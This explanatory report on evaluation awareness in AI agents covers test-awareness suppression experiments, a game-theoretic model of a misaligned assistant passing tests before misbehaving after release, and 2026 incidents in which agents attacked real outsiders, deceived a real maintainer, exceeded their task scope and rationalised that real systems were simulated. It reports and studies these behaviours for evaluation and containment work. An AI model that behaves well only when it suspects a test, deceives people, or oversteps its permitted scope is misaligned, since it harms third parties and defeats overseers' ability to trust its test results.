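The obvious next step for invented scenarios is to remove artificial cues. When Sonnet 4.5 compared a record from the institute's software with one from the original version of Petri, the tool that software builds on, it judged the institute's record less test-like 74 per cent of the time. All the tested models also mentioned testing less often in the institute's version. This is good evidence that models had been recognising the test from its environment, but the sabotage tasks themselves still looked suspicious.

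Removing cues can also hide an agent's awareness that it is being tested. In Petri, when the tested agent remarks that it seems to be in a test, the model running the test can rewind the conversation and try another approach. The final version of the conversation may contain no such remark because the agent stopped suspecting a test, or because it stopped saying so. Souly and colleagues think the second effect is minor with current models, which do little to search for such versions. It could grow if testers kept editing a scenario until the remarks disappeared. The retailer should therefore check the edited scenario with a measure it did not use to guide the editing.

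Evaluators can compare an agent's test behaviour with deployment records without having to build a convincing fake. If the agent makes unauthorised payments in 1 per cent of sandbox cases and 4 per cent of matching real ones, the sandbox is misleading, whether or not the agent recognised the test. Mowshowitz uses a version of this argument in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* to defend that model's good results, arguing that it also improved on tests it could not have known were tests, because they presented situations it could easily meet in deployment.

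His argument counts against the idea that awareness explains all of the improvement, but it doesn't extend to bizarre or high-stakes scenarios. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that awareness had partly caused the model's low rates of deception in those scenarios. Deployment records also become available only after the agent has started work, and analysts will miss any misconduct that the records don't capture.

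### Suppressing the internal signs of awareness

Anthropic's researchers tried to change whether Sonnet 4.5 believed it was being tested, without changing the test. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with test awareness, such as one for fake or suspicious content, and subtracted them while the model worked. If the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, this should increase misconduct.

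| Test | Mentions of testing before suppression | Misconduct before | Misconduct after | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the pattern | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one honeypot, the model had access to files that proved its own wrongdoing and a chance to delete them without the deletion being recorded. It normally refused, but it deleted the files when one pattern was suppressed. Its normal reply had not mentioned testing, which suggests that unspoken awareness of the test may have contributed to the refusal.

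Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested, but that it had also improved in other ways, since it still misbehaved less than its predecessor. The results fit this reading, and the zero result could not rule out a rate as high as the peak of 8 to 9 per cent.

Other explanations are possible, because subtracting a pattern may do more than remove a belief. The pattern might combine awareness with ethical caution, so that removing it weakens both. The model deleted the files without its usual deliberation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have damaged the model's reasoning.

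As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random patterns. This reduced mentions of testing less than suppressing the awareness patterns did, and it produced no misconduct, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. However, only some of the awareness patterns matched the random ones in strength. The others, which came from contrasting pairs of sentences, varied in strength, so the control is weaker evidence about them.

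Anthropic also ran the experiment on later models. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, particularly cooperation with misuse. The company offered two readings, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Either the model would be more willing to help with misuse in real settings than the tests suggest, or checking whether it is being tested is part of how it detects misuse, and it would do the same with a real criminal. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be hard to test. Researchers could look for the same internal pattern in records of real attempts at misuse. If it appears there as strongly as in the tests, that would support the second reading, under which suppression exaggerates the danger.

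Suppression is therefore most useful as a warning. A rise in misconduct under suppression is a reason to distrust the original score, but the new rate is not an estimate of what the agent will do in deployment. Only people who can alter the model's internal activity, usually its developer, can use this method.

### When the agent has a reason to pass

In the mixture formula, recognition is something that happens to an agent. Kovařík and colleagues argue that testers should also ask what an agent would gain by passing the test. They work out the consequences using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions.

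Their example is a coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning that it prefers to plant security flaws in its users' code. Before testing the assistant, a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is misaligned. The company gives it 1,000 tests and releases it only if it plants no flaw in any of them. After release, users give it 10,000 jobs.

A misaligned assistant that plants flaws at random in 1 per cent of jobs has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing 1,000 tests, or about 1 in 23,000. But an assistant that can always recognise a test will behave until its release, so passing proves nothing about its intentions.

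Suppose instead that it can never tell a test from a job, and that it gains nothing from honest work or from staying unreleased. It has to choose one probability *p* of planting a flaw each time. Its expected number of flaws after release is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing, and the second is the number of flaws it plants if it passes. Their product is largest when *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing and plants about ten flaws if it does. The tests catch it 63 per cent of the time, and make it behave well in nearly every job even when they miss it. But they give much less reassurance than the random model suggests, because an assistant that passes still has a chance of being misaligned of 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or about 27 per cent.

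The most useful result is that, when an agent only sometimes knows whether it is being tested, the value of adding tests depends on where the clues appear. Suppose a real job occasionally contains something that no test could, such as a confirmation from a live bank. A misaligned agent may do best to behave until it sees that proof, and if it does, more tests will never catch it. If the clues are mostly in the tests, the agent can take their absence as a sign that it is probably on a real job. It may then misbehave in a test that happens to contain no clue, so more tests can help catch it.

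This suggests a gap in the usual remedies, which focus on removing signs that a test is artificial. The designers should also list the signs that appear only in deployment, and either copy them into some tests or hide them from the deployed agent. The retailer, for example, could hide the bank's confirmation codes from its refund agent.

The analysis assumes an agent that cares only about what happens after release and plans accordingly. There is little evidence that current models do this consistently. Anthropic points out that its results for Sonnet 4.5 could arise without sophisticated deception, because noticing a test might remind a model of its ethical principles.

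Kovařík and colleagues reply that an agent need not plan anything for the problem to arise. In one experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers checked at set times how quickly each program multiplied and tried to weed out the fast ones. The programs evolved to multiply slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time. Training that rewards good behaviour in recognisable tests could select for a similar pattern. This is a good reason to consider incentives even for agents that don't scheme, but it gives no reason to trust the figure of ten flaws. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple models.

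The effect of incentives is hard to test directly. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, the threat of being changed might give a model a motive for sabotage, but it also tended to make the Opus 4.5 version more suspicious. If misconduct had fallen under the threat, it would have been unclear whether the motive had no effect or the model had recognised the test.

### How agents differ from human players

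People in a wargame always know they are playing, but wargames are still useful. A designer can assume *d* is 100 per cent for every player and so doesn't need the mixture formula. Players tend to be too bold, but this distortion is fairly well understood, and it matters less when a sponsor only compares two versions of a game.

None of this carries over safely to AI agents. Recognising a test can make an agent more careful or more reckless, so a tester doesn't know which way to correct the result. An agent may also have more to gain from a false performance than an officer in a wargame, because the retailer will give the agent the refund job based on its score, while the officer won't be given command of a fleet for playing cautiously.

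The share of tests that agents recognise also changes between versions. If the current refund agent recognises 80 per cent of its tests and a new one recognises 90 per cent, observed misconduct will fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent even if both agents misbehave in 5 per cent of the cases they take to be real.

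## When an agent takes real systems for a simulation

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. Suppose a developer accidentally connects the refund sandbox's payment tool to the retailer's live bank account. An agent that has noticed the customers are artificial may decide the money is too, and pay out thousands of real pounds. In 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests made this kind of mistake several times.

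### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running agents on two cyber ranges. It had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, went beyond the exercise and tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. It also tried to deceive the project's maintainer, whom it called a "persona", meaning a simulated character. The maintainer was a real person and refused the code.

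AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs and reports no evidence that they caused harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. That figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

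Flaws in the test contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to involve outsiders, either. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI said at the time that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### Adding evidence that the maintainer was real

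If the false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for AISI published in November, tested this. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its record into a summary and works from that. The researchers produced such a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas", then made as many as 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

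In some trials the agent resumed its task, and a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions. In others, the researchers asked the agent directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still continued in all 25 samples with all 16 edits. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of continuing is above about 89 per cent. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The true rate with this prohibition could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

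These results are evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it did not know the maintainer was real. They are weaker evidence about why it first chose to attack, because the edited summary still listed further steps against the maintainer. An agent that had known from the start that the maintainer was real might have written a different plan.

The gap between models' answers and actions also depends partly on the question. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued when they said that continuing would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

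### The case for "motivated reasoning"

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it finish the task acceptably. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. This doesn't follow, because many human programmers use such assistants. If the file is equally likely in a real project and a staged one, finding it should not change the agent's estimate of whether the project is real.

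Another argument was that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes the exercise required the attack. Mythos 5 also took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged, although the model was released that year.

Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on, without good reason. A second model reviewed the results of the agent's actions in 25 runs. It found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in one.

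This is good evidence of bias, but weaker evidence for any particular cause. The written reasoning and the answers both come from the model under investigation, and may not reflect what produced its actions. The reviewers also knew that the maintainer was real, which may have made them more critical of arguments for the wrong answer. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that leads to completed tasks, but they had no access to the training records and call their evidence indirect. They studied only cybersecurity exercises.

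### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic had already found similar behaviour in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Unlike AISI, which had meant its agents to have internet access, Anthropic had told its models they had none, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open.

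The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself otherwise and published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, and was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped.

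In September, Anthropic revised this account after finding a fourth incident, from January. It now thought that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and it conceded that the models' statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. When researchers reran the internal model from points in its record, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The single run was a poor guide to what usually happens, as a wargame played only once can be.

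Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. Fresh copies of the model were shown the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the record, and judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent that way, had attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

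Part of this gap is reasonable. The fresh copies were asked a direct question, while the original was not and was relying on a false assurance that it had no internet access. A well-made cyber range is also supposed to look real. But further experiments suggest that the false assurance was not the whole problem. Researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the sandbox about 45 per cent of the time, with or without the added signs.

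An unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped the agent from publishing the package there, but in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated server instead. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns had followed. This may help explain AISI's results, since the 16 edits were scattered through a long summary that also contained the agent's plan.

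Anthropic, unlike AISI, could examine the training records. It found examples of biased reasoning in them, but these did not become more frequent as training went on. That counts against the simplest version of the idea that training rewarded such reasoning, though Anthropic did not find another root cause.

### Eight models in 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts and named the systems the agent was allowed to attack. The final unauthorised step was an attempt to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

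| Model | Runs | Attempted the final step | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

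The low scores have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have scored higher. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its record in 153 of 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

That looks like better conduct, but Opus 5.5 and the other newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a test of their conduct rather than their skill. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. An agent that suspects such a test may hold back. If Opus 5.5 had suspected one in, say, 95 per cent of its 300 runs, only 15 runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't. With no attacks in those 15 runs, its true attack rate when it doesn't suspect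 a test could still be as high as 18 per cent.

Anthropic's own replication of the Mythos 5 incident gives some reason to think the improvement is real. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But those two models scored 1 per cent or less in AISI's test, so a sponsor could not apply the rate from either test elsewhere. Anthropic is also cautious because the newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

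### What Astra's two percentages allow

The mixture formula from the previous section shows how little can be learned from the totals for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. Let *a* be its rate of attempting the final step in runs where it called its tool results fabricated, and *b* the rate in the other runs. Then

0.32 = 0.89*a* + 0.11*b*

Astra made the attempt in about 96 of 300 runs and called its results fabricated in about 267. It did not call them fabricated in the other 33 or so, which most resemble real use. From these totals, the attempt rate in those 33 runs (*b*) could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, while the rate in the other 267 (*a*) must be between about 24 and 36 per cent.

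A breakdown would settle the value of *b* for this test, but neither the text of the November study nor that of an earlier study of Astra gives one. The earlier study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), put Astra's overall rate at 29 per cent.

Even with a breakdown, nobody could assume that the belief caused the attacks. Astra often called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another. It was also sometimes wrong about the evidence, once claiming that a 64-character string had to be fake because it had only 63 characters.

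In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts at the final step fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The simulation was no more realistic than before, so doubt that the systems were real cannot fully explain the original 26 attempts. That doubt may still have contributed, since an agent that thinks it is in an exercise might ignore possible harm but obey the exercise's rules.

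As in the refund sandbox, the same ten scenarios had no manager to answer the agent. Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs, but the reply was always an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission. Such messages are standard in tests of agents, but some of the attacks might not have happened if a person had been there to refuse. Running the scenarios again with a simulated supervisor who says no would show how many attacks a refusal prevents.

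The ranking of models also depends on the test. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's test, Astra attempted the final step more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding rarely gives an agent a reason to attack outsiders, while AISI's scenarios give it a hard task and a record of failed attempts.

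### Realism without real access

AISI allowed internet access partly for realism, since a human attacker would have it. But a test's realism depends on what the agent perceives and its safety on what the agent's actions can reach, so designers can control the two separately.

| | Agent thinks its surroundings are real | Agent thinks they are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Contained sandbox** | Good evidence of its conduct, and no outside harm | Doubtful evidence, and no outside harm |
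| **Open connection** | Possible harm that the agent knows about | Possible harm that the agent thinks is imaginary |

Better realism moves a test from the right-hand column to the left, but only containment moves it from the bottom row to the top, and containment has to work whatever the agent believes. AISI now says good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. It is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and finer controls on network access.

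For the refund agent, the payment tool should return realistic confirmations but have no password for the live bank. Before the test, an engineer should try to send £1 from inside the sandbox to an outside account and check that the payment fails. Anthropic's tests had no such check, and telling the models they had no internet access did not close the connection.

If the agent needs software from the internet, the designers can supply a local copy of a public library. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the copy will lack recent files and the agent may notice. If a test needs live access, the designers can allow connections only to named sites and block the agent from posting anything to them. A clear list of permitted targets barely reduces realism, since professional security testers work from one too.

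Monitoring must not depend on the agent's beliefs either. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor that checks where data is going would not have that weakness. AISI discovered its own incident when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system.

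### Whether to count misconduct in a suspected simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the agent said it was in a simulation. Agents have also claimed that real people and companies were simulated, so the claim does not reliably show that an action was harmless. It may also be an excuse for the misconduct rather than its cause. Souly and colleagues add that attacking a target outside the permitted scope is a failure to follow instructions, whether or not the target exists.

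The argument for discounting such misconduct is that the agent may be right that the system is simulated. An officer who sacrifices a ship in a wargame would not necessarily do the same with a real crew. Likewise, an agent that correctly identifies a server as fake may behave better with a real one, so evaluators who count every attack at full weight could judge an agent dangerous when the problem is a badly built sandbox.

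How much this matters depends on how often the agent takes real work for a simulation. According to an OpenAI figure cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic. If Astra had the same rate, and attacked in 24 to 36 per cent of those cases, its mistaken belief would add only about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to its rate of misconduct in equally tempting real situations. The unknown rate *b* would matter far more. But in a cybersecurity exercise with an open connection, an agent may take nearly everything for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. In that case, *a* is close to the agent's actual rate of misconduct.

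The recommendation is therefore right for deciding whether an agent has a fault and how securely to contain it, but it does not justify using 32 per cent as a forecast of Astra's conduct in deployment. Testers should publish the overall rate along with separate rates for runs in which the agent called its surroundings real, called them simulated, did both or did neither. They should also record whether each statement came before or after the misconduct, because a statement made only afterwards is more likely to be an excuse.
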